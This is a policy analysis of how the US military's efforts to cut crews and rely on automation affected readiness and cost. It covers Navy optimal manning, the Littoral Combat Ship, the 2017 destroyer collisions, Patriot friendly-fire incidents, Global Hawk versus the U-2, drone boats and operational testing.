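In October 2001 the Navy began trials of a plan it called "optimal manning" on the cruiser USS Mobile Bay and the destroyer USS Milius, to see whether new watch routines and better use of technology could reduce the work at sea without weakening the ships. It stopped posting lookouts on each side of the ship in ordinary conditions, and it merged watch stations so that one sailor did what several had done before. In March 2004 it applied the results to the rest of its cruisers and destroyers.

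GAO's *Military Readiness* (2010) gives the average enlisted crews before and after. The number of officers hardly changed.

| Average enlisted sailors per ship | 2001 | 2009 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruiser: required | 383 | 301 | −21% |
| Cruiser: assigned | 342 | 291 | −15% |
| Destroyer: required | 324 | 259 | −20% |
| Destroyer: assigned | 290 | 240 | −17% |

At the average cost given earlier for a service member, 50 fewer sailors on each destroyer would save the Navy about $6.7 million a year per ship, and the government as a whole about twice that. Enlisted sailors cost less than the average, so the saving is somewhat smaller. The Navy also has to employ fewer people overall to save this money, not just move them to other jobs.

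### Why the Navy's figures showed little shortage

The table shows that in 2001 the average cruiser had 89 per cent of the enlisted sailors it officially required. By 2009 it had 51 fewer enlisted sailors but met 97 per cent of its requirement, because the requirement had also fallen.

This happened partly because the Navy had changed the way it calculated the requirement. In simplified form, the calculation is

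sailors required = weekly hours of work × (1 + allowance for delays and fatigue) / weekly hours per sailor

In February 2002 the Navy raised the standard week at sea from 67 to 70 hours and cut the allowance from 20 per cent to between 2 and 8 per cent. It also halved a separate allowance for getting equipment ready and putting it away, from 30 to 15 per cent.

Suppose a ship has 10,000 hours of work a week. Under the old standards, with a 67-hour week and a 20 per cent allowance, it needs 10,000 × 1.20 / 67, or 179 sailors. With a 70-hour week and a 5 per cent allowance, it needs 150. The requirement drops by 16 per cent although the amount of work is the same. The real model is more complicated and may not apply the allowance to every kind of work, so this only illustrates how much the change mattered.

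GAO found no evidence that the Navy had done the analysis its own rules required for such a change. Officials said they had altered the standards to bring requirements down to the number of posts the Navy was then funding. They argued that the old requirements were too high because ships had long managed with fewer people. They also cited a study by the Center for Naval Analyses, a research group that works for the Navy. That study covered only one ship, and its researchers had warned against using it to lengthen the working week on others. The Navy's own auditors criticised the changes in 2005. The Navy replied that it had requested funding for a proper study in 2006, but four years later GAO found no sign of one.

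The calculation also left out work in port. The Navy had assumed, without checking, that a ship was always busier at sea. Sailors on 11 ships said port work was growing because the Navy had tightened its rules on guarding ships against terrorists and had reduced the shore workshops that used to help with repairs. Fewer people were available for this work, since sailors take leave and attend courses while their ship is in port.

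An internal Navy study in 2014 found that sailors at sea were working about 90 hours a week, according to GAO's *The Size and Composition of Navy Ship Crews* (2017). With training and administrative duties, they were on duty for 108 hours. At 90 hours each, 240 sailors do as much work as 309 would in the standard 70-hour week. Much of the Navy's apparent efficiency therefore came from longer hours, for which it paid nothing extra.

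The Navy finally studied the working week across the fleet in 2018 and changed its standards in January 2019. When it recalculated crew requirements, it added 32 posts, or about 10 per cent, to each destroyer in its main class and 23 to each ship in one class of amphibious transport. At the same average cost per sailor, 32 more sailors would reduce the annual saving on each destroyer by about $4.3 million.

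### Costs after the cuts

In 2010 the Navy concluded that its optimal manning initiative had harmed ships' readiness, and began to restore crews. GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) compared costs from the start of the initiative to 2015. For most ship classes, personnel costs fell and stayed lower even after the Navy put some sailors back. But maintenance costs rose enough to cancel the saving, and the total cost of operating and supporting the ships went up. The maintenance backlog also grew, during the initiative and after it ended.

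In a 2017 blog post, *Right-Sizing Navy Ship Crews*, GAO wrote that the experiment "backfired" and that maintenance costs rose by tens of millions of dollars. GAO was more cautious in the full study, where it reported that Navy officials blamed the higher maintenance costs on smaller crews, longer deployments and other factors, and did not try to work out how much each had contributed. The figures therefore show that the Navy failed to save money overall, but they don't show that it would have spent less if it had kept its sailors.

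The Navy made several other changes at the same time. It lent sailors to the Army and Marine Corps for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2003 it replaced a six-month course for new officers with computer discs to study on board, saving about $50 million a year. Ships' leaders complained that people trained by computer needed more teaching when they arrived, and that the smaller crews had fewer people to teach them. CNA, which runs the Center for Naval Analyses, lists optimal manning as only one of five changes to crews in those years, alongside cuts to training and maintenance support.

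The records of the ships' condition are also hard to interpret. Navy inspectors found 1 of 59 cruisers and destroyers unfit for sustained combat between 2003 and 2007, but 6 of 26 in 2008 and 2009. GAO thought there were too few inspections each year to establish a trend. If nothing had changed, a rise this large between the two periods would happen by chance about three times in a thousand. However, choosing the dividing year after seeing the results makes the rise look more striking than it is. The ships' condition may also have declined more than the inspections showed, because crews had begun to rely on people from other ships and bases to help them prepare.

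Serious accidents showed no clear trend. Cruisers and destroyers had 7 accidents in the two most serious categories from 2001 to 2003, 18 from 2004 to 2006, and 13 from 2007 to 2009.

Sailors could see that smaller crews were worse at resupplying at sea. Destroyers used to take on supplies through two stations at once, but with fewer sailors they could operate only one. The destroyer and the supply ship therefore had to spend longer side by side, which is dangerous.

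The years after 2010 suggest that crew size was not the only problem. *Navy Readiness* (Pendleton, 2017), a GAO director's testimony to the Senate, shows that the average number of reports of broken or degraded equipment rose between 2009 and 2014 by 69 per cent for ships based in the United States and by 116 per cent for those based overseas. The Navy was restoring crews for most of that time. Some of the faults may have come from repairs that smaller crews had put off, but the difference between the two groups suggests that heavy use of the ships also contributed. The Navy scheduled cruisers and destroyers based in Japan to be deployed 67 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for those based in the United States.

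### A ship for 40 sailors

The Littoral Combat Ship (LCS) took the idea much further. The Navy wanted a cheap warship for shallow coastal waters that could carry different equipment for fighting small boats, clearing mines or hunting submarines. It planned a core crew of 40, plus 15 to 20 sailors to operate the mission equipment. A frigate had about 170 people and a destroyer about 250.

The Navy's plan combined automation with moving work off the ship. The ship carried no administrative staff, and contractors were to do most of the routine maintenance in port. Three crews would take turns on two ships, so that one ship could stay abroad while its crews changed.

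In March 2013 the Navy sent the first ship, USS Freedom, to Singapore for ten months to test these arrangements. Studies in 2012 had warned that 40 people were too few, so the Navy sent a core crew of 50, which later became the standard. Adding beds for a larger core crew would have required major design changes.

Adding ten sailors did not solve the problem. GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2014) reports that the crews averaged about 6 hours of sleep a day, no more than earlier studies had found with crews of 40. The Navy standard is 8 hours. Engineers slept even less than the average. Navy officials replied that sailors don't realistically expect eight hours at sea and may prefer to spend some of that time on other things. But the crew's sleep fell sharply when major equipment failed, so choice can't explain the whole gap.

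The core crew also depended on people who were not supposed to do its work. Sailors assigned to the weapons and boats stood watch and repaired engines. Between two and six contractors were on board during the Pacific crossing, and members of the engineering department said the ship would not have got under way without them. This help might not be available on other missions. The submarine-hunting equipment, for example, came without the engineers who looked after the boats.

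Maintenance ashore needed many more people. About 30 contractors flew to Singapore for five days of work every 25 days, and 60 to 70 came for two weeks every 120 days. That equals roughly a dozen extra people working every day of the deployment. Sailors still had to train newcomers and accompany them in areas with sensitive equipment, even for jobs as simple as changing batteries.

Freedom spent 58 per cent of its time in port in Singapore, while other ships deployed to the region typically spent about 20 per cent. The maintenance schedule accounted for some of this and breakdowns for more. One Navy office counted 55 lost mission days, though others counted 28. The Navy did fit sensors to air compressors that had often failed before, and replaced them before they broke. Technology could evidently reduce some of the work, but not enough to make up for the missing sailors.

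### What the small crew cost

By 2014 the number of people ashore supporting the LCS had grown from a planned 271 to 862. GAO estimated that each LCS, including its mission equipment, would cost about as much per year of its life as larger ships with bigger crews, including frigates and destroyers, and possibly more.

The Defense Department objected that the comparison was inaccurate. Its records for the older ships left out some of the cost of modernising them, maintaining their software and starting their programmes, which would understate what those ships cost. The ships were also at different stages of their lives. GAO acknowledged these gaps but kept its comparison, noting that the Navy had used the same records for its own LCS estimate.

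The objection is a good reason not to rank the ships precisely, but there were also reasons to think the LCS figure was too low. The Navy had prepared its estimate for the ship itself in 2011, before it added the ten sailors and most of the shore staff, and gave that estimate only a 10 per cent chance of being high enough. The comparison also did not account for the older ships' ability to do more. If the Navy needs something only a destroyer can do, a destroyer that costs the same as an LCS is a much better buy.

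Later estimates show that cutting the crew saved so little because personnel were a small part of each ship's running costs. In 2019 the Navy expected each LCS to cost $59.4 million a year to operate and support, not counting its mission equipment. GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2022) breaks this down into $10.9 million for the ship's personnel, $18.5 million for maintenance and $30 million for everything else. Even if the Navy had removed the entire crew at no extra cost, it would have saved only 18 per cent of this annual cost. The Navy's estimate for operating and supporting all 35 ships over their lives, mission equipment included, rose from $38 billion to more than $60 billion after inflation.

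### Orders before results

The Navy committed to most of the class before it knew whether the small crew would work. By July 2014, a few months after Freedom came home, it had accepted four ships and ordered 20 more. It had not yet deployed the version with a different hull overseas or finished developing any of the three sets of mission equipment. GAO had recommended in 2010 that the Navy assess the risks of its plans for crews, training and maintenance. The Navy only partly agreed when GAO repeated the advice in 2013.

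Ordering the ships early made the problem harder to fix. The Navy could add people to a destroyer's crew fairly easily, but a Littoral Combat Ship had a fixed number of beds. The Navy had also left much of the technical information needed for repairs with contractors, so it could not simply give the repair work back to sailors.

After engine failures on two ships, the Navy reviewed the programme in 2016. It merged the core and mission crews into a single crew of about 70 and assigned two crews to each deployable ship. Every sailor still had to do several jobs, so anyone who left unexpectedly was hard to replace.

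The equipment remained unreliable. The Pentagon's testing office declared both versions of the ship unsuitable for operational use in 2016 because they broke down too often. By the time of its 2022 study, GAO had counted engine failures on 10 of 11 deployments. The Navy deployed no LCS between December 2017 and May 2019, and in 2020 it ended two deployments early because of propulsion trouble. In January 2021 it refused to accept any more Freedom-type ships until the builder fixed a fault in the gear that combines power from the diesel and gas turbine engines.

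Most of this is not evidence about crew size, because a badly designed gear would also fail on a ship with 200 sailors. The small crew mattered more once something had gone wrong, because there were fewer people to prevent or repair faults and less room for spare parts. In at least one case the crew caused the damage, when sailors on USS Fort Worth ran the gear without oil in 2016. The Navy has blamed the class's engineering failures on poor training as well as faults in design and construction.

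The Navy has since given up much of the original idea. By May 2024 it had told GAO that it was replacing the two alternating crews with a single, larger crew, following a defence law for fiscal 2023. That crew will do the ship's maintenance, as crews do on other classes. The Navy had also cancelled the submarine-hunting equipment, and seven ships were inactive or decommissioned. The mine-clearing equipment became ready for use in 2023, about 13 years later than the Navy first planned. As of April 2025 the Pentagon had not produced a full plan for correcting the class's faults.

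Each ship's cost will remain difficult to calculate. The Navy's database used to divide the maintenance bill for mission equipment evenly among all the ships, including those that carried none. Naval VAMOSC's *Release Notes* (2025) for the database show that it no longer assigns these costs to individual ships. This removes a misleading figure, but anyone comparing the LCS with another ship now has to add the equipment costs separately.

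### The collisions of 2017

In June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. In August ten more died when another destroyer, USS John S. McCain, collided with a tanker near Singapore. The Navy's habit of assigning too few people to its ships contributed to both collisions, according to *GAO Urges U.S. Navy to Improve Ship Crewing Data Management*, an article on the shipping news site gCaptain.

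Pendleton was more cautious when he testified that September, before the Navy had published its findings. He said the crew cuts of the early 2000s had been made without analysis to support them and might now be creating safety risks. Some sailors were working more than 100 hours a week. He gave as much attention to training. Ships based in Japan had no dedicated time for it, and in June 2017, 37 per cent of their crews' warfare certifications had expired, up from 7 per cent in January 2015.

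The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported on the McCain in 2019 and the Fitzgerald in 2020. It found that the Fitzgerald's bridge team had failed to give way to the other ship in time. It also blamed the Navy for poor oversight of the ship's schedule, training and crew fatigue. It blamed the McCain's collision mainly on poor Navy oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. The people on watch on the McCain's bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous day.

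The McCain's touch-screen controls contributed more directly to its collision. One sailor could steer and control the speed from the same console, but the captain noticed that the helmsman was struggling to do both and ordered the crew to move the speed control to a second sailor at the next console. Someone mistakenly moved the steering there too, and the helmsman thought the steering had failed. The crew then tried to slow the ship, but the controls for its two propellers were not linked, so they slowed only one and the ship turned into the tanker's path. The Safety Board concluded that the design of the touch screens had made these errors more likely. Some of the sailors on watch were on loan from a cruiser with different controls and had not had enough training on the McCain's.

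The system clearly combined two people's work and made a dangerous mistake easier, but it's less clear that the Navy bought it to save on personnel. A console that one person can operate helps a navy that wants smaller crews, but navies also replace old controls for other reasons. In 2019 the Navy decided to put mechanical throttles back on its destroyers after sailors said they preferred them.

Personnel savings probably contributed to the collisions by tiring crews and weakening their training, but they can't fully explain them. The Navy had cut crews on all its destroyers, and had partly restored them by 2017. Yet three of its four serious accidents at sea that year involved ships based at Yokosuka in Japan, home to only 13 of its 277 ships. Those ships sailed in busy waters and had no time set aside for training. The Navy was also keeping about 100 ships deployed, as it had in 1998, when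 the fleet was a fifth larger. Larger crews might have coped better with that schedule, but the schedule came from a demand for more deployments than the fleet could easily supply.

### Where the work went

Counting only the people on board can be very misleading, as the LCS shows. In 2019 the Navy planned 66 crews of about 70 sailors for 35 ships, or about 132 sailors per ship. The 862 shore staff add about 25 per ship, for a total of about 157, not far below the 170 or so on a frigate. The comparison is a little unfair to the LCS, because frigates also need help from shore and the second crew was meant to let each ship spend more time abroad. But it leaves out the LCS's contractors, and most of the apparent reduction from 170 people to 40 still disappears.

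Contractors earn no military pensions, so using them could have reduced deferred compensation. But the pressure to have fewer sailors on the ship led the Navy to pay more for the same maintenance work elsewhere. In April 2013 a study for the Navy compared five alternatives to the contractor system for ships abroad and recommended giving the work to Navy personnel on shore to save money.

On older ships, the remaining sailors worked longer hours and maintenance costs rose. A manager responsible only for personnel would still have considered the cuts a success. Other departments bear much of the cost of pensions and veterans' benefits, but the Navy paid for both personnel and maintenance itself, and it still took until 2010 to change course.

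### Whether the Navy knew

The Navy intended to cut crews without accepting worse ships. It told its trial crews to maintain combat capability and seems to have believed that they had. The shortfall went largely unnoticed at first, but the Navy had made it hard to see by not counting work in port and by changing its standards without testing them.

That explanation becomes weaker with time, because the Navy came to know about the shortfall and still tolerated it. Its auditors questioned the standards in 2005. A Navy study found the 90-hour week in 2014, but the Navy kept the 70-hour standard for more than four years, until after the collisions. Internal studies of the LCS had made about 170 recommendations by 2012, many of them about tired and poorly trained crews, and the Navy kept ordering ships.

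Saving on personnel explains well how these problems began, but not as well why they lasted. The Navy restored crews on its older ships and added sailors to the LCS, so it was willing to give up some of the savings once the harm was obvious. It kept buying the LCS partly for other reasons, among them that it wanted more ships and had already signed contracts.

Since then the Navy has admitted that its ships need more people but hasn't managed to provide them. GAO found that between October 2016 and September 2020, the average gap between the number of enlisted sailors its surface ships required and the number they had grew from 8 to 15 per cent. Part of that growth may reflect the Navy stating its requirements more honestly. But until February 2021 the Navy tracked only the posts it had funded, so it wasn't measuring the full gap. In a review using figures from November 2024, GAO found that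 surface ships still lacked enough qualified maintenance staff and were still postponing repairs. Trouble recruiting and training sailors may now explain the shortage better than a wish to save on their pay.

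## Procurement histories: shortfalls accepted, corrected or refused

The US Navy's ships got worse gradually, and for years much of the problem did not show in the Navy's own figures. The buyer's decision is easier to see in other programmes, because testers often reported a machine's faults before the buyer used it, fixed it or dropped it. For each programme, it matters whether the buyer said it wanted to save on personnel, whether tests or use revealed a shortfall, whether the buyer fielded the machine anyway, and whether it later fixed the fault.

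### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. A small crew controls its radar and launchers from a van. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, found that Patriot units also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight clear successes and one probable one.

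In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot system fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), an Army Research Laboratory engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly, and the Army first told crews not to use the automatic mode. It changed its mind after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which were too fast for people to handle each step.

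In 2003 Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on radar, and the crew had less than ten seconds to decide. Units then began keeping their launchers on standby to allow a second look. Before the next accident, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only that crews prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile found the F/A-18 while searching for the nonexistent target.

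Hawley writes that the Army reduced both the experience and the training of its Patriot crews between the two wars. His earlier study, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), found that developers had assumed automation would reduce the need for training, and that the Army often put inexperienced people in key crew posts. *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018) describes the assumption about training as a common mistake, because operators of an automated system also have to monitor it and coordinate with it. Hawley co-wrote that paper, so it is not independent support.

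Hawley blames the crews' inexperience on routine personnel practices that move soldiers between jobs, and does not claim that the Army did any of this to save money. Inexperienced crews are cheaper, though, since an army that kept operators in post for the several years they need to become competent would pay higher salaries and more pensions. Some of the skills needed to track aircraft had also declined after twelve years of training that concentrated on ballistic missiles, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that the automation itself was mainly for speed.

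The Army had plenty of warning. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it detected, and Hawley had written a paper in 1992 on the dangers of automated air defence. An Army investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003. Developers had assumed that operators would catch the system's mistakes, but nobody had tested this.

The size of the shortfall depends on how we measure it. Two of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft, but with so few engagements the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. The Board noted that some 60 batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could kill someone. It also found that the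 electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that batteries had weak links with other air defence units, causes that had little to do with Patriot's crews.

The Army fixed part of the problem. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, describes a new control called Weapon Safe, which makes Patriot wait for an operator's consent. The Army also taught crews to question the system, but did not lengthen their training much. Errors like those of 2003 were still frequent in a 2006 test of new software, and Hawley reported in 2017 that they still occurred in tests when something unexpected happened.

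Automation did not have to produce less capable crews. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system and concludes that organisations can use similar technology in very different ways.

### Global Hawk and the U-2

The US Air Force wanted the Block 30 version of its Global Hawk drone to replace the crewed U-2. The drone's main fault was that it broke down too often. The Air Force required it to provide effective coverage for 55 per cent of a 30-day period of nearly continuous operations, but it managed 27 per cent in the operational test from October 2010 to January 2011, according to *Global Hawk*, an assessment by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E).

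The drone's pictures met or exceeded most requirements, but its equipment for intercepting signals did not consistently deliver useful results. DOT&E concluded that Block 30 was not effective for nearly continuous surveillance. UAS Vision's *U.S. Air Force Testers Find Global Hawk ‘Effective with Significant Limitations’* reports a milder verdict from the Air Force's own testers. Northrop Grumman, which makes the drone, told FlightGlobal that aircraft already deployed were achieving more than 90 per cent "mission effectiveness", and that low rates were common in new types of aircraft.

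The Air Force sent Block 30 Global Hawks to three regions in early 2011, before DOT&E published its report on them in May. Shephard Media's *Block 30 Global Hawks receive USAF IOC* reports that the Air Force saw a critical need for the aircraft, and that they supported disaster relief in Japan and NATO operations over Libya.

The Air Force also acknowledged that its policy had been to accept weaker sensors in exchange for a drone that could stay in the air longer, according to AIN's *U.S. Air Force Defends Global Hawk Grounding Decision* (2012). It did this to get more hours of surveillance, not to employ fewer people.

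In early 2012 the Air Force decided to drop the uncrewed Global Hawk Block 30 and keep the U-2. General Norton Schwartz, its chief of staff, said the two aircraft cost about the same to operate, roughly $32,000 an hour, and that keeping the U-2 would save $2.5 billion over five years. An official quoted in *Air Force Budget Request Reflects Changing Needs, Official Says* called the U-2 "a stronger system". The Air Force probably would not have kept the crewed aircraft if the cost of pilots had been its main concern.

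Congress kept a Northrop Grumman drone in service although its buyer considered it inferior. The Center for Public Integrity's *The huge drone that could not be grounded* (2013) attributes this to the company's campaign donations and its access to members of Congress. Neither reason is related to soldiers' pay or pensions.

In February 2014 the Pentagon reversed its position and chose the Global Hawk drone over the U-2. Chuck Hagel, then defence secretary, called the decision a close call and said that the drone now cost less to operate and had greater range and endurance (AIN, *Pentagon's Next Budget Would Retire U-2, A-10*, 2014). The drone's sensors were still a concern, and an official said that matching the U-2's would have taken a "significant, long-term investment" (Inside GNSS, *Pentagon Chooses Global Hawk over U-2, Trims Other Unmanned Systems*).

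Of these cases, the 2014 decision comes closest to supporting the argument, because lower operating costs helped persuade the Pentagon to choose an aircraft with weaker sensors. But Hagel did not mention personnel savings, and later cost studies suggest that much of the RQ-4's cost advantage came from flying more hours.

By 2017 the Air Force had corrected most of the reliability problems, according to DOT&E's *RQ-4B Global Hawk*. But it had not run a full retest to confirm this, because the earlier plan to retire the drone had disrupted the programme.

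Congress has repeatedly demanded evidence that the U-2's replacements can do its job. The defence law for fiscal 2007 barred the Air Force from retiring any U-2s that year, and required the defence secretary to certify before any later retirement that they "no longer contribute to mitigating any gaps" in intelligence, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The law for fiscal 2021 allowed a waiver if the secretary certified that the Pentagon could fill the gap cost-effectively, according to MiGFlug, a commercial aviation blog. Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, signed one in October 2023. In 2024 members of Congress moved to block the retirement again, while the replacements were still "largely undefined", according to The War Zone's *U-2 Retirement Reprieve Emerges In Proposed Defense Spending Bill* (2024).

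The Air Force asked to retire its last 23 U-2s in fiscal 2027. A House spending bill from June 2026 would allow only two retirements and provide $81 million for maintenance to restore four other U-2s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U-2 Would Avoid Chopping Block Under Draft Spending Bill*.

These conditions look like a sensible safeguard against replacing a crewed aircraft with something worse, but some members of Congress may simply dislike retiring aircraft, crewed or not. Congress has also protected the Global Hawk drone. The Air Force planned to retire its last Global Hawks by fiscal 2027, and a U.S. Senate defence bill for fiscal 2026 included an extension of the minimum number it must keep.

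### The Navy's drone boats

The US Navy's small drone boats had several accidents in tests in 2025. In one test off California, a boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit its side, flew over the deck and landed in the water. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, reported in August 2025 that the boats came from two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea.

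A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat suddenly accelerated while a crewed support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical treatment. Reuters' sources blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from another supplier. The Pentagon paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, one of the companies providing that software.

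The Navy was already using this type of boat. It set up a squadron for BlackSea's boats in San Diego in 2024, and by the end of 2025 it had also given Saronic a production agreement worth almost $400 million. It is unclear whether the companies have fully fixed the faults.

Personnel savings explain this case poorly. The Navy wants large numbers of small boats mainly to make it harder for China to invade Taiwan, and Ukraine has shown that such boats can sink warships. Many of the boats would do work the Navy has never assigned to sailors, so it would pay for them in addition to its existing payroll. Esper's 2020 remark about saving sailors concerned the larger uncrewed warships.

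The accidents are also weak evidence of how these boats compare with crewed ones, because they happened in tests, which are supposed to find faults, and nobody has published how many hours the boats had run. The towing accident does show that an uncrewed vessel can endanger the people working near it.

### Ground robots the Army refused

The US Army has been more willing to abandon large ground robots. In 2000 Congress set a goal of making a third of the military's ground combat vehicles uncrewed by 2015. Future Combat Systems, the Army's main modernisation programme of that decade, was to provide robots along with crewed vehicles, drones and a network connecting them. Its main stated purpose was a lighter force that could deploy quickly.

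Robert Gates, then defence secretary, cancelled the programme's crewed vehicles in 2009. He was concerned about the cost, and thought the designs did not reflect what the Army had learned about roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. The robots were kept at first. But when soldiers tried out the first set of equipment, including a small ground robot and a small drone, it broke down far more often than the Army allowed. In 2011 the Pentagon dropped that drone and a larger armed robot, but kept buying the small robot.

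The Army's next major attempt was the Robotic Combat Vehicle, an armed robot that would travel with crewed vehicles. The Army halted the programme in 2025. Army leaders said that a vehicle costing about $3 million made little sense if a drone costing less than $1,000 could destroy it. They still wanted ground robots and began looking for cheaper ones.

The personnel savings would also have been small. In a 2020 experiment in Colorado, each control vehicle carried a driver, a gunner and four soldiers who operated two robots. A Bradley, the Army's main infantry fighting vehicle, has a crew of three, so replacing one with a robot that needs two operators would save one crew member. A $3 million robot that lasted ten years would cost $300,000 a year before maintenance, more than the roughly $268,000 a year that one service member costs the whole government. Personnel savings could not have covered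 the robot's cost unless each operator controlled more than one robot.

The vehicle was expensive and easy to destroy, and the Army cancelled it, as a buyer comparing costs and results would be expected to do. The Army did not say that it cancelled the vehicle because it was less capable than soldiers.

### Comparing the decisions

| Programme | Was saving on people a stated aim? | Did tests or use show a shortfall? | Did the buyer field it anyway? | Did the buyer fix the fault? |
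|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | No. The main aim was speed, but developers also expected to need less training | Yes, in tests and then in combat | Yes | Partly |
| Global Hawk Block 30 | No. The aims were endurance and, later, lower operating costs | Yes. It provided 27% coverage against a required 55%, and had weaker sensors than the U-2 | Yes, before the test report | Mostly, but without a full retest by 2017 |
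| Navy drone boats | Not for the small boats, though Esper gave it as an aim for larger uncrewed ships | Yes, in the 2025 tests | Yes | Unclear |
| Future Combat Systems robots | Not the main aim | Yes, poor reliability | Only the small robot | The Pentagon dropped the larger one |
| Robotic Combat Vehicle | Not the main aim | Army leaders thought it too easy to destroy for its price | No | The Army looked for something cheaper |

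No programme in the table both aimed mainly to save on people and fielded a machine despite a known shortfall. The Littoral Combat Ship comes closer, because the Navy wanted a small crew and kept ordering ships after being warned in studies that 40 sailors were too few.

### Drones that the owner expects to lose

Sometimes a buyer asks for lower reliability from the start. After losing dozens of MQ-9 Reapers in the war with Iran, the Pentagon began looking for cheap, long-range drones that might eventually replace the Reaper. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon to explore cheaper replacements for the MQ-9 Reaper*, reports that the Massed Modular Aircraft project aims for a drone that can fly in numbers large enough to absorb losses and still overwhelm an enemy's defences. By then the Air Force had only about 135 Reapers, each costing about $30 million.

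In attritable design, the owner accepts losing many machines because they are cheap, so the designer may leave out backup systems or use parts with a short life. Global Hawk's 27 per cent was a failure because the Air Force had asked for 55. If it had asked for 25 per cent at a much lower price, the same result would have been a success, and the buyer would have known what it was getting.

Accepting more accidents can make sense if the enemy is likely to shoot the drone down anyway. Let P be the price of a drone, a its accident losses per flying hour and c its combat losses per flying hour. The cost of losses per hour is

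P × (a + c)

Suppose a basic drone costs $5 million and 15 are lost in accidents per 100,000 flight hours. Adding backup systems raises the price to $7 million and cuts losses to 3 per 100,000 hours.

| Combat losses per 100,000 hours | Basic drone, cost of losses per hour | Drone with backups, cost of losses per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $750 | $210 |
| 15 | $1,500 | $1,260 |
| 27 | $2,100 | $2,100 |
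| 60 | $3,750 | $4,410 |

In peacetime the backups easily pay for themselves, but above 27 combat losses per 100,000 flight hours, the basic drone is cheaper. The Reapers lost in the war with Iran would amount to about 15 per 100,000 hours if spread over a normal year's flying by the whole fleet, but the rate over Iran itself must have been much higher. A reliable drone may therefore be better for routine patrols and a less reliable one for missions against strong air defences.

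The calculation leaves out operators, failed missions and damage on the ground. A drone crash that may harm nobody in the desert could kill people in a city.

A buyer can also accept losses by not paying for protection. General Atomics sells pods that help a Reaper decoy or jam incoming missiles. But Houston Cantwell, the retired general who once oversaw drone pilots, told Task & Purpose that before the war no one had thought the pods were worth the investment.

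Buyers could misuse the label "attritable" by applying it to a machine only after it has failed a reliability test. Publishing the reliability requirement before testing would make this harder.

### What operational tests reveal

A fault can stay hidden until ordinary users operate a system under realistic conditions. Flying only two or three times a week, Global Hawk provided about 40 per cent of the coverage commanders requested, and only nearly continuous flying showed how much further coverage could fall. In August 2011 the Air Force halted another Global Hawk test because of a serious fault in the aircraft's control software. Developers had found the fault in earlier testing but underestimated how much it would matter on real missions.

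Hawley writes that the Pentagon usually leaves most of the serious evaluation until a system is nearly complete, when there is rarely enough time or money to redesign it. *Machine Failing* (2024) links how the military buys and develops software to later accidents, including the Patriot shootdowns.

Tests can also miss the human part of a system. In the 2006 Patriot test, the Army treated soldiers' performance as a support issue rather than part of the system's performance. The participating unit was poorly trained, so it was hard to tell whether the new software or the unit's preparation was at fault.

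Congress created DOT&E in 1983 because it did not trust the services to judge their own weapons. The services run most operational tests, while DOT&E approves the plans for major programmes, analyses the results and reports to Congress. By law, a major programme normally needs DOT&E's report before it can begin full-rate production. The Air Force was still able to send Global Hawk abroad before the report was ready.

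In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and to end its contractor support. He said a review had found some of its work redundant or not essential, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year, about the price of ten Reapers. The order left DOT&E's legal duties in place but removed the outside analysts who helped with much of its technical work. The services can still find faults in their own tests, but fewer independent people will check their conclusions. For Global Hawk, an independent check produced a much clearer warning than the Air Force's verdict.

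Part of the saving from the cut came from spending less on testers and contractors, rather than on soldiers. If the cut lets more faulty machines through, this saving on staff will have lowered the quality of weapons even though no one compared a machine with a soldier.

### The case for fielding early

People can also die while a military waits for a better machine. Gates argued in 2009 that troops at war needed a 75 per cent solution within months rather than a 99 per cent solution after years. He pushed the Pentagon to buy heavily armoured trucks quickly for Iraq, although they rolled over easily and handled poorly off the road. The Air Force reasoned similarly when it rushed the Predator into service and deployed Global Hawk early.

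In February 1991, a software timing error stopped a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia from engaging a Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 US soldiers. The Army had already written a correction, but it reached the battery the day after the attack. The case supports getting fixes to troops quickly. It also supports better testing, because the error grew the longer the system ran and a long enough trial could have revealed it.

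Requiring human approval can also be dangerous. Hawley supports a high level of automation against large missile attacks, which could overwhelm a crew trying to approve every shot. If the Army had banned Patriot's automatic mode in 2003, its crews might have avoided shooting down the F/A-18 but let some of the nine ballistic missiles through.

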